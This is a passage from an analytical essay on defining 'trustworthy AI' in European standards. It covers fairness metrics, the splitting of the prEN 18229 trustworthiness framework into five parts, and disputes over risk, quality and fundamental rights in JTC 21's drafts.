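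The same conception leads to different metrics in other settings. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful mistake may be a missed illness. In hiring, Rawls's demand for fair opportunity takes priority, so the assessor should test whether an applicant's social background affects the result.

A different conception can also lead to a different metric in the same setting. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take an insurance example from Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, who start from Aristotle's maxim of treating like cases alike and from insurance's purpose of sharing costs. Under one conception, "risk solidarity", everyone shares the risks equally, as in many health insurance schemes, while under another, "chance solidarity", people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck.

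Suppose an insurer has two groups of drivers of equal size. Drivers in group A cost an average of €300 a year in claims, and drivers in group B cost €600. If we ignore overheads, everyone pays a premium of €450 under risk solidarity. Under chance solidarity, drivers in group A pay €300 and drivers in group B pay €600. A test for equal average premiums would pass the first scheme and fail the second. A test that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims would do the opposite. The metrics conflict, but each follows from a conception of solidarity that the insurer can state and defend.

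The method does rule out some choices. An insurer that advertises solidarity between all its customers cannot then choose the test that suits individual pricing. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the danger of such choices with greenwashing, in which companies with poor environmental records publish only the figures that make them look good. If a provider has to write down its conception before it chooses a metric, an auditor can check whether the metric follows from the conception.

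The method is much weaker at choosing between conceptions. The welfare agency's model flags innocent people more often in one group than in the other, although its flags are equally reliable in both. Someone who follows Rawls would probably compare how often the model flags innocent people in each group, because losing an income by mistake is the worst outcome for a claimant. Someone who follows Baumann and Loi's reasoning could say that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, and test whether the flags are equally reliable. Both could complete the two steps correctly. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the loan argument relies on Rawls's influence and does not defend his conception. They expect such disputes to remain difficult, and recommend that assessors be open about which conception they adopt and why.

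Trustworthiness would also need more steps than fairness, because it has more parts. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp ask assessors to justify the weight of each element, but both their worked examples end in a single comparison between groups. They do not show how to weigh explainability against accuracy.

### Whether a new definition changes the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method could not help people puzzled by an ordinary concept. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Offering the textbook changes the subject, however good the book is. A job applicant who asks whether a hiring tool deserves trust could make the same complaint if the provider replies that the tool meets a standard's definition of trustworthy AI.

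Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that some tasks need a specialised tool. This is a good answer for auditors, who need a definition they can apply consistently, but less so for the applicant, who was not looking for a specialised definition.

Viehoff argues more convincingly that a revised concept keeps to the same subject if it still serves most of the old concept's functions. Astronomers who adopted the new definition of "planet" were still classifying bodies in orbit round the sun. This test also helps identify when the charge of changing the subject is fair. Viehoff accepts that a concept of trust with no connection to people's emotional responses would be a different concept. A definition of trustworthy AI that covered only average accuracy would be open to a similar charge, because people whom an accurate system treats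 badly could not use it to express their distrust.

A committee can avoid Strawson's objection, that redefining a concept changes the subject, by dropping the word "trustworthy" and certifying only that a tool meets certain accuracy limits. But this would not settle what trustworthy AI means.

### Whether choosing a purpose reopens the dispute

A more damaging objection is that conceptual engineers only move the disagreement. If a concept's purpose determines its best definition, people who disagree about the definition can disagree about the purpose instead.

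Queloz and Bieber describe two points at which people can disagree about a concept. They may want different things from it. If they want the same thing, they may still disagree about which concept would achieve it, because the effects of a new concept are hard to predict. For example, Nietzsche's idea of the *Übermensch* ended up serving the nationalists and antisemites he despised. Even the concept of human rights has critics who think it has drawn attention away from inequality.

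Suppose a committee agrees to define trustworthy AI in a way that helps people decide when they can safely rely on a system. An employer relies on a hiring tool to find good staff, while an applicant depends on it for a fair hearing. When the committee asks whose reliance it means, the original dispute returns. It could choose a purpose that nobody would reject, such as protecting people, but such a general purpose supports almost any definition. The function that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give for fairness, promoting social harmony, has this weakness because followers of Rawls and of Aristotle can both claim to serve it.

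The objection is less serious in a narrow setting. Most people who buy car insurance accept that it exists to share the cost of accidents, so they can argue about premiums without first agreeing on a theory of justice. A legislature can also supply the purpose. The aims in Article 1 of the AI Act include protecting people's rights, which rules out a definition that serves only buyers. But they also include improving the internal market, and the Act does not specify how to trade one aim off against another.

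A more modest approach would be to define only what people need to share. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast distinguishes the core meaning of a value word, the minimum speakers must share to coordinate, from the deeper meaning they still dispute. For trustworthy AI, the core might be the failures that people already agree on. As with Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, a committee would then have a list of systems to reject but no account of which of the others deserve trust.

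### Arguments about words that are arguments about decisions

If two delegates mean different things by "trustworthy", they may seem to have no real disagreement and to need only different words. Gallie's answer to this challenge depends on an exemplar that all sides accept, which trustworthy AI lacks. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) answer the challenge without relying on an exemplar.

In one of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, two cooks taste a pot of chili. Oscar says that it is spicy and Callie says that it is not. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by their own threshold for "spicy", but they still disagree because each is also arguing for a particular way of using the word. The choice matters because cooks tend not to add more spice to a dish that everyone already calls spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an exchange in which people use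 a word in conflicting ways to promote views about how they should use it.

Two delegates on a drafting committee could be in the same position. Both accept every figure in the welfare model's results, yet one says the model is trustworthy and the other says it isn't. A glossary with separate entries for "trustworthy in the engineer's sense" and "trustworthy in the claimant's sense" would make their meanings clear, but the delegates would still have to decide which sense should earn a certificate. Their argument over the word is therefore an argument about who should bear the consequences of the model's mistakes.

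Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, point out that participants in such arguments may act in bad faith, may differ in power, and may really be addressing a larger audience. A company's delegate might defend a narrow definition because a broad one would be expensive, but argue that the narrow one makes the drafting clearer. The other members would do better to ask what each definition would require companies to do than to consult a dictionary.

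*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that metalinguistic negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell assume, partly because Plunkett and Sundell have to explain why speakers don't notice what they are really communicating. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that people can have a genuine dispute about values without negotiating over a word, and can negotiate over a word without disagreeing about values. For example, engineers may argue about "robustness" only because they want their documents to match. These criticisms matter less for drafting committees than for everyday conversation, because delegates know that they are choosing a definition. But Marques's point still means that the values behind a particular dispute have to be shown, not assumed.

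### Whether standards bodies can make a definition stick

Most conceptual engineers can publish arguments for their definitions but cannot make people use them. They may also meet resistance, and *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* argues that some people have good reasons to obstruct a change. A provider has such a reason, for example, if its product would fail under a new meaning of "fair".

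How hard it is to change a word's meaning depends on the scale of the change. Plunkett and Sundell contrast a few people agreeing to count hot dogs as sandwiches for some local purpose with an attempt to change what "sandwich" means for everyone who speaks the language. A small group can often reach the local agreement by talking it over.

Queloz and Bieber argue that a society can give an institution the power to ensure that a concept is adopted, and that some societies have done so in medicine and law. The World Health Organization periodically revises its *International Classification of Diseases*, and doctors, insurers and regulators adopt the new categories. Lawyers learn during their training whose definitions to follow. Cappelen may be right that nobody controls how English develops, but that claim is less plausible for the meaning of a diagnosis on an insurance form.

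European standards bodies can change how providers use a term only if it carries legal effects, and "trustworthy" does not. Most providers, for example, will adopt a harmonised standard's measure of accuracy at work, whatever they think of it, to gain the presumption of conformity. A standard also can't change what rejected job applicants mean when they say they don't trust a machine.

Queloz and Bieber think that limits on this kind of power are good, partly because it could be abused. A government that could decide what words mean might begin with improvements, but it could not guarantee that its successors would do the same. They also argue that a democracy needs the consent of its citizens, who judge the use of power with concepts such as legitimacy. If those in power could shape that concept, they could ensure that whatever they did counted as legitimate. Consent would then be a product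 of their power and could not check it.

"Trustworthy" is open to the same manipulation, since people use it to judge companies and governments. If a committee's definition replaced the ordinary one, a person harmed by a certified system could no longer call it untrustworthy without seeming to misuse the word. This is far from the present situation, and a presumption of conformity does not stop anyone from criticising a product. The worry applies more to advertising than to law, because a company could present compliance with a technical standard as proof that it deserves trust.

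Queloz and Bieber accept institutional control over concepts where a profession needs it, provided that the institution's power covers only a limited domain, it says openly that it is changing a concept, and others can hold it to account. Technical standards meet the openness condition well, at least once published, because they state their definitions. They meet the limited-domain condition less well, since the AI Act's standards cover decisions about jobs, education and credit that affect people far outside any profession. A doctor can object to a new disease category through the profession, but a loan applicant has no such body to object through. Accountability depends on who sits on the standards committees and who can overrule them.

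### A definition for a stated purpose

Conceptual engineering is most useful to a standards body when the purpose is narrow enough to state. For example, a committee that wants to help public employers choose recruitment tools could define a tool as "trustworthy to applicants, for the purposes of this standard" if the rates at which it wrongly rejects qualified people differ between groups by no more than a stated margin, every rejected applicant receives reasons, and a named official can reverse the result. The definition specifies whom it concerns and what it is for, and it is exact enough for two assessors to apply. It also does most of the jobs on Viehoff's list, since an applicant can tell from it when to stop checking and when to complain.

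A critic could fully understand this definition and still deny that a tool which meets it deserves an applicant's trust. She might think the margin too wide, object to the company's use of the data, or believe that software should not rank people for public jobs at all. The committee could reply that her objection goes beyond its stated purpose, and she could answer that it chose the wrong purpose, without either side being confused about the word. Employers could meanwhile use the standard to compare tools, and the committee could consider her objections when it next revised the text.

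## How the European trustworthiness standard was drafted and divided

In 2023, JTC 21 began a project to write a European standard on the trustworthiness of AI. The committee planned one document that would explain trustworthiness in general and set requirements for it. By August 2026 the project had become five documents, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. All five share the title *AI trustworthiness framework* and the number prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

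### The original plan

The project's first title was "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation", according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website on standards. By 2024 "characterisation" had become "framework". *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, gives the scope at that time. The document would contain terminology, concepts, guidance and "high-level horizontal requirements" (general requirements for AI in any sector) covering "foundational aspects and characteristics of trustworthiness". It would also include a method for adapting the requirements to particular stakeholders, domains or applications.

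That method could have filled a gap in ISO's definition, which does not specify whose expectations count. For a recruitment tool, it might have explained how the requirements change when the person relying on the tool is a rejected applicant rather than the employer.

Some of the drafters described their aims on the website of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports experts who work on standards. *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* presents the framework as an "entry point" to more detailed standards on data, cybersecurity and the five subjects that now have their own parts. One aim was to clarify who has to meet which requirement, and when. This was difficult because the AI Act's categories, such as "deployer" and "affected person", do not match the roles the industry uses. *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi*, StandICT.eu's profile of one of the experts,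 describes the framework as a "single reference point" for several legal obligations and as a way to increase public trust "by clarifying what makes AI trustworthy".

The committee sent a working draft to national experts on 12 November 2024. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) gave 10 December as the deadline for comments. CEN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for sending the draft to public enquiry, but the committee sent the first part more than fifteen months after that date.

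### From one document to five

The first division came in May 2025, when DIN registered a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from Serbia's standards institute, shows that Part 1 still covered logging, transparency, human oversight and, as a separate subject, the "AI Trustworthiness framework" itself. Each part kept the original scope statement and added one sentence about what that part covered.

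Both were close to public enquiry by the end of that year. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave the expected dates as 23 January 2026 for Part 1 and 11 February for Part 2. According to the February 2026 edition, the working group reviewed the last objections to Part 1 on 7 and 9 January and sent the final version to the European Commission. Part 2 was due to follow within weeks.

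Neither document reached public enquiry in that form. On 11 March ISS recorded a new Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight", which left Part 1 with logging alone. A JTC 21 plenary meeting began the same day, but the record does not show who decided on the change. By the end of May, DIN listed Part 3 as covering only human oversight.

Transparency had moved to Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the part's new title as "Transparency", while DIN still lists the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a new summary about transparency. The move left accuracy and robustness without a part number, and in August DIN registered them as two new projects, Part 4 and Part 5. This may have been only a renumbering, and the new projects may reuse the text that was nearly ready in February.

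The changes have already made some official advice out of date. A guide to accuracy by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, directs providers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the number of the transparency standard.

The latest public records give the following position for December 2026:

| Part | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | Public enquiry ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026 |
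| 2 | Transparency | 13 | Still a draft; German edition for comment planned for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | Public enquiry began in summer 2026; German comments closed on 7 October |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |

The enquiry dates for Part 1 come from ISS and those for Part 3 from DIN. In November, *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, still described Part 2 as a draft.

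CEN forecasts that Part 1 will be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment and similar uses but three months after the Commission's standardisation request expires. Publication could come earlier, because measures CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 let them skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. If they skip it, the committee would not deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard.

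### The old and new scope statements

The new scope of Part 1 is much shorter than the old one. Under it, Part 1 provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for logging of AI systems" and is not specific to any sector. Parts 2 and 3 have the same statement with a different subject, as does StandICT.eu's entry for Part 4.

The word "trustworthiness" now appears only in the title, not in the scope. The requirements are no longer called "high-level", and the method for adapting them to stakeholders and domains is gone. The intended readers are still organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

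ETUC's February 2026 newsletter already described Part 1 in the new terms, when the part still covered logging, transparency and oversight. This suggests that the committee gave up the general account of trustworthiness before it separated logging from the other two subjects, although a newsletter's summary is not an official scope statement. Catalogues have been updated slowly, and DIN's entry for "Part 1: Logging" still gives the scope of the original framework.

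Some of the general material has moved to a separate technical report, TR 18347. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will explain how the standards relate and outline key terms and concepts. It will contain no requirements or guidance and give no presumption of conformity. A definition of trustworthiness there could help readers, but no product would have to satisfy it.

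### What Part 1 requires of a provider

The public sample of Part 1 includes the full list of contents, the definitions and the first requirements. It stops partway through a table in clause 5.2, so only the headings of the later clauses are public.

The definitions clause has 26 entries, eleven of which come from the AI Act with small changes, such as dropping the opening "a". "Trustworthiness" is not among the 26. A later clause could define it, but a reader would expect to find the definition here.

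The main requirement is that an AI system can record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event is a change of state or circumstances, such as a drop in prediction accuracy or a change in security status. It can also be an expected change that fails to happen. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor it in use.

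The provider then has to decide how traceable the system should be, given its intended purpose and the hazardous situations the provider has identified. Certain answers trigger further duties. If a possible harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider has to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source.

Suppose a provider is applying this to a recruitment tool. One hazardous situation is that an update makes the tool reject qualified applicants because they have had career breaks. The harm may be irreversible, since the employer will have given the job to someone else by the time anyone notices. The provider would therefore need to keep the logs for as long as such a pattern might take to emerge, which could be several hiring rounds. A provider that had never thought of career breaks would not have this reason to keep the logs, so the logging depends on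 the quality of the risk assessment. For this reason, Part 1 makes the separate draft standard on risk management one of its three normative references, which are documents that a provider has to apply along with it.

According to the contents list, the provider's remaining tasks are to:

- choose which events to log, and keep reassessing the choice
- store the logs, protect them and respect privacy
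- record events that may indicate a substantial modification
- keep extra records for remote biometric identification, such as which database the system searched and who reviewed the result
- describe the logging in the technical documentation and the instructions for use

These requirements are useful, and two assessors could agree on whether a provider meets many of them. They could check whether a log exists, whether it records a given update and how long the provider keeps it. They might still disagree about whether the provider chose an "appropriate" level of traceability.

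Part 1 is also fairly clear about whom the logs are for. A note defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct how the system was working, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Deployers use the logs to monitor the system. The note does not mention the people the system assesses, so a rejected applicant would probably have to rely on an authority to check the records. However, Part 1's definition of harm covers economic interference with someone's fundamental rights, even if that person is unaware of it. This is broader than the definition in ISO's TR 24028.

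### Why the committee divided the document

No public document explains the division. ETUC's February newsletter does not mention a plan to divide Part 1, and the catalogue entries for the new parts give no reasons. JTC 21's drafts are confidential while work continues, so the reasons may be in papers that only its members can see. Three explanations are plausible, and each accounts for a different part of what happened.

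The simplest explanation for the division is that the committee followed the law. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* links the framework to items 3 to 7 of the Commission's standardisation request, and the five parts now cover those items in the same order. The request fits the division better than the Act does, because Article 15 deals with accuracy and robustness together. The renumbering also suggests that someone wanted the series to match the request, since it would have been easier to leave accuracy and robustness in Part 2 and give transparency a new number.

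The drafts also follow the Act closely in their details. Part 1 repeats, in order, the three purposes for logging listed in Article 12, and has a separate clause for each of the four things that the article requires certain biometric systems to record. DIN's contents list for Part 3 has separate clauses on the interventions that Article 14 requires: disregarding, overriding and reversing a system's output, and bringing the system to a safe state.

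But the law cannot explain why the committee divided the standard in 2025 and 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already named the same subjects in the same order. That list explains where the committee divided the standard, but the committee still spent more than a year on a single document.

A second explanation is that the Commission wanted precise requirements that an assessor could check. It had requested objectively verifiable criteria, and a framework of "high-level" requirements was unlikely to provide many. In November 2025, Commission officials confirmed to JTC 21 that they would assess every requested standard before it went to public enquiry. Part 1 covered three subjects when the committee submitted it for this assessment early in 2026, and one when it went to public enquiry in May. The Commission's review of the cybersecurity draft had already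 led to what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". MLex's *AI Act standard setters' work needs many fixes* also reported that the Commission's first assessment of the drafts had found many problems.

Given this sequence, the Commission's assessment probably contributed to the second division, but the assessment's result is not public. The Commission may also have influenced the text earlier. According to a JTC 21 presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Commission's AI Office was continuously assessing the drafts.

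A committee could write five precise chapters in a single document, but with separate parts, a finished one does not have to wait for the others. Logging was probably the easiest to finish, since an international standard on it, ISO/IEC 24970, was already well advanced. Smith, in *AI regulation, standards and reality*, describes Part 1 as a European regulatory layer on top of that standard.

Robustness was harder to standardise. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on what should stay stable and under which disturbances. A recruitment tool might give the same ranking when applicants change the layout of their CVs, but a different one when they hide instructions to the software in them. The paper found that the planned standards were still too general to help a provider choose between tests, and proposed adding layers for particular contexts. The original framework's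 method for adapting requirements could have partly met this need.

The third explanation is that the drafters avoided a dispute about trustworthiness that they could not settle. This would explain why the most contestable material disappeared from the scope, namely the characteristics of trustworthiness and the method for applying them to different stakeholders. It would also explain why terms and concepts were moved to a report with no legal effect.

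The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. JTC 21's presentation to the Council mentions the time needed to reach consensus among stakeholders, along with technical complexity and a large number of inexperienced drafters, but it does not mention a disagreement about the meaning of trustworthiness. If the committee had only needed a definition, it could have copied ISO's, as it did for several other terms. Once each part covered a single subject, a definition of trustworthiness may have been unnecessary, since logging requirements, for example, do not depend on one. An editor might have deleted it without any dispute.

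The committee very probably chose where to divide the document because of the request, and the timing was probably due to the Commission's assessment and the pressure of time. Avoidance may also have played a part, particularly in the change of scope, but showing that would require minutes or testimony from the drafters. Whatever the motive, the committee no longer has to agree on what trustworthiness is to finish the standard.

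### Trustworthy or only compliant

If CEN and CENELEC publish all five parts and the Commission cites them, the provider of a recruitment tool that satisfies every part will gain a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements those parts cover. Such a tool would keep good logs, come with clear instructions, let recruiters override its rankings, and be accurate and stable.

The tool may still not be trustworthy, even on the official European account. The *Ethics Guidelines* include fairness and effects on society among their seven requirements, and neither has its own part in the series. JTC 21 is covering bias in a separate standard, prEN 18283, and risk management in another. Unless Part 4 turns out to require similar accuracy for different groups, a tool could meet the whole "trustworthiness framework" and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. A provider could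 apply the other standards too, but that would only extend the presumption of conformity to more articles of the Act.

How much the standard leaves out depends on the conception of trustworthiness. For an engineer who equates it with reliability, Parts 4 and 5 cover most of what matters, although they are the least advanced. Someone who agrees with O'Neill that people need evidence to place their trust well would value logging and transparency, but would want to know whether applicants get any of that evidence. In Metzinger's view, a standard could not make a machine trustworthy, however many parts it had.

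The series title is easiest to defend as a general label for the technical areas that the standards address, which is how the Commission's Joint Research Centre uses "AI trustworthiness". Specialists will probably understand it that way, but the public may not. A company whose recruitment tool met only Part 1 could truthfully advertise that the tool conformed to the European "AI trustworthiness framework", and a job applicant could not tell from the name that this meant only that the tool kept proper records.

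## The disputes over risk, fundamental rights and bias in the European drafts

JTC 21 can finish its trustworthiness framework without defining trustworthiness, but its other standards need definitions of "risk", "quality" and "bias". Each definition helps to settle whose interests a provider has to protect, even though these terms sound more technical than "trustworthiness" and engineers already use them every day. Whose interests to protect is a large part of the disagreement over trustworthy AI.

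### Two meanings of "risk"

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. ISO and IEC published a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and adopting it would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had assessed this standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" between the standard's and the Act's concepts of risk, and a difference in the overall purpose of their management systems.

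ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad, so the chance of winning a new market is a risk, just as the chance of losing a lawsuit is. ISO/IEC 42001 follows this approach. JTC 21 took its definition from product safety instead. The October 2025 draft of its own quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with people's fundamental rights.

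| | ISO's general definition | European drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What risk is | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| What is at stake | Whatever the organisation wants to achieve | Mainly people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Possible effects | Good or bad | Only bad |

The two definitions can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a company's recruitment tool wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year because they have had career breaks. Correcting the fault would cost €400,000. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so the company puts the chance of exposure at 2 per cent a year, and estimates that exposure would lose it €2 million in contracts. Over the five years it expects to sell the tool, the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 × €2 million, or €200,000.

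If the company's objective is profit, it should leave the fault uncorrected, because the correction costs twice as much as the expected loss. If risk means harm to people, the company should correct it, because 1,500 people will almost certainly lose a fair chance at a job, and most of them will never get that chance back. Secrecy reduces the company's expected loss but worsens the harm to applicants, who cannot challenge a decision they don't understand.

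ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects individuals and society, and the organisation can make fair treatment one of its objectives. A company that took this seriously would correct the fault in this example under either definition. But the company would still decide how much weight to give the applicants' interests against its other objectives, and a law on high-risk AI has to work for companies that give those interests very little weight.

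The Commission objected more to the purpose of the ISO standard than to its procedures. JTC 21 reused several of those procedures, and its draft clause on documenting failures to meet requirements is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft also uses "risk" in two senses. One clause requires the provider to plan for risks to the quality management system, such as a shortage of expertise, and a note distinguishes these from the risks that an AI system poses to people.

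ETUC reported in February 2026 that CEN and CENELEC had put ISO/IEC 42001 to a vote for adoption as a European standard, though not as a harmonised one. If they adopt it, Europe will have two AI management standards with different concepts of risk, which companies may confuse. A provider that follows only the ISO standard will gain no presumption of conformity.

### Quality without the customer

JTC 21 also changed the definition of quality. ISO defines it as the degree to which something fulfils requirements, which can include what customers expect. The committee deleted "degree of" and limited the requirements to those set by regulation. It also narrowed ISO's definition of "requirement", which covers needs and expectations that are "generally implied". In the European draft, an expectation must be both stated and obligatory.

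Under prEN 18286, the quality of a recruitment tool depends on whether it complies with the AI Act, regardless of how clumsy it is or how much employers love it. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality management.

The change partly fills a gap in ISO's definition of trustworthiness, which doesn't specify whose expectations count, by using the legislature's. An applicant who wants reasons for a rejection can rely on the standard to the extent that the law gives applicants a right to them. This is a good way to settle who decides, since a parliament has a better claim than a committee to choose between employers and applicants, but it works only where the law is specific. The Act relies on standards to explain requirements such as "acceptable" risk, so a standard that defines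 quality as compliance with the Act leaves "acceptable" unexplained.

### What the Commission found in February 2025

European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and reported three main kinds of problem: the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. None of these is a disagreement about values, but the officials were using a checklist about clarity, testability and consistency with the law, so they were unlikely to record any disagreement as one about values.

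The complaint about detail was partly about how much discretion providers would have. According to Smith, the drafters are not allowed to let a provider make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing its safeguards from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 lets it do. A vague requirement has the same effect, because the provider has to decide what it means.

A year later, the standards still did not fit together well. The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* requires providers to apply Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, which in turn requires them to apply the risk management standard. The risk draft gives Part 1 its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the version of Part 1 sent out for comment that month covers only logging. The quality management draft of October 2025 refers readers to Annex F of the risk draft for guidance on fundamental rights, but by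 May that guidance was in Annex C and there was no Annex F. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they matter because a provider that follows a reference to the wrong document may overlook a requirement.

### EN 18286, from a failed vote to the Official Journal

The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first of JTC 21's own standards for the Act to reach public enquiry. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith. National standards bodies could vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including ETUC for trade unions, ANEC for consumers and Equinet for national equality bodies.

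The draft fell short of both thresholds for approval, which are the number of national members in favour and their share of the vote when weighted by population. ETUC counted 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and anyone who disagreed with an answer could ask for reconsideration at a five-day meeting in London in early March.

CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version of EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In late July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The Commission then cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it took legal effect on 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement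 to 19 October.

The citation covers Article 17. A recruitment tool provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gains a presumption that its quality management system is lawful, but this presumption does not extend to the tool's remaining risks or its training data. So the first AI standard with legal effect under the Act covers how a company organises its work and gives a job applicant little information about the tool.

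The public can see little of what changed between the failed draft and the final text. The October draft was for organisations that provide AI systems in general. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* gives the final scope, which adds that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk systems. The final scope also no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system, a common aim in ISO's management standards. Both changes bring the text closer to what Article 17 covers, so they look like legal corrections.

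### Objections and replies

JTC 21's working papers are confidential, so outsiders cannot match the 1,288 comments to the organisations that made them or read the editor's answers. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the process becomes more open, the published texts and a few public statements are the main evidence of what each side wanted.

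Consumer representatives were pleased with the result. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as bringing consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", and notes that ANEC's experts had argued for clear requirements from the start. The safeguards are mostly indirect, because a quality management system makes a provider check for unfairness systematically, but other standards have to specify what to look for.

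Trade unions have an interest in whether companies must consult workers. The October draft said that a provider "should consider" consulting affected people about fundamental rights when it decides what a system is for and again when it validates the system. Since "should" is only a recommendation, a provider could decline to consult anyone and still conform. An example beneath the second recommendation calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about tools for recruiting or managing them, but an example imposes no duty. This looks like a compromise in which supporters of compulsory consultation got strong language and opponents kept the weaker verb, though the text alone cannot prove that.

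The same draft was stricter about what happens after a product goes on sale. The provider "shall" then monitor whether its safeguards work, and must use feedback from affected people to do so. The draft therefore gave a rejected applicant a firmer place in the process once the tool was in use than while the company was designing it. JTC 21 may have changed these provisions after the vote.

Small companies usually worry most about the cost of paperwork. Smith reports that the drafters set no separate requirements by company size but tried to avoid ones that would be unsuitable for small and medium-sized businesses. Article 17 also allows a provider to scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, as long as it keeps the same level of protection. This approach is reasonable for most of the document but less convincing for fundamental rights, because a tool sold by a company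 with five employees can reject as many people as one sold by a company with five thousand.

A more basic objection is that rights are too vague for engineers to assess. ANEC and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights presented a study in February 2026 that supports the opposite view. According to ETUC, the agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts in fields such as education, employment and policing, and concluded that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible and helps to create the trust that innovation needs. Interviews can show that companies are able to think about rights, but they are weaker evidence that two companies would reach the same answer, which a standard needs.

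### Fundamental rights as a kind of safety

Both drafts handle fundamental rights with tools from product safety. The risk draft borrows some of its vocabulary from the risk management standard for medical devices, where the method is well established. The provider looks for hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, reduces the risks, and evaluates the risks that remain.

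The probability of harm is often easier to estimate for devices than for rights. Hospitals record infusion pumps that deliver the wrong dose, so a manufacturer has some idea how often it happens, but hardly anyone records how often software turns down the better candidate. With other rights, the probability is easy to state but useless. An exam system that films students in their bedrooms interferes with their privacy every time it runs, so the probability is 1, and multiplying by it does not help to decide whether the interference is justified.

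European law already lets authorities and courts accept limits on many rights, including privacy, if the limits are necessary and proportionate, but it allows no exceptions to some others, such as the ban on torture. Annex C of the risk draft, which covers fundamental rights, has one section on how legal protection of rights varies in strength and another on setting criteria for acceptable interference. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance without adding requirements.

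Severity raises a different difficulty. In the quality management draft, a provider judging the severity of a risk to rights has to consider several things:

- the nature and strength of the harm
- how many people it affects
- whether anyone can put it right
- whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk

A note adds that severity need not be a number. This is sensible because a lost job interview and a leaked medical record have no natural common unit. But it also means that two careful providers can consider the same list and rank the same harms differently.

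The quality management draft also covers fundamental rights in its emergency procedures. If a system leads to a breach of the laws that protect these rights, the provider has to report it as a serious incident within 15 days of learning that the incident is probably linked to the system. The limit is ten days for a death. For a recruitment tool, this reporting duty could be one of the strongest protections in the document, but it depends on someone noticing the breach.

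### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not say who judges. The risk draft gives that job to the provider, who must set objective criteria for acceptability and then evaluate the remaining risk against them. The draft's scope states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

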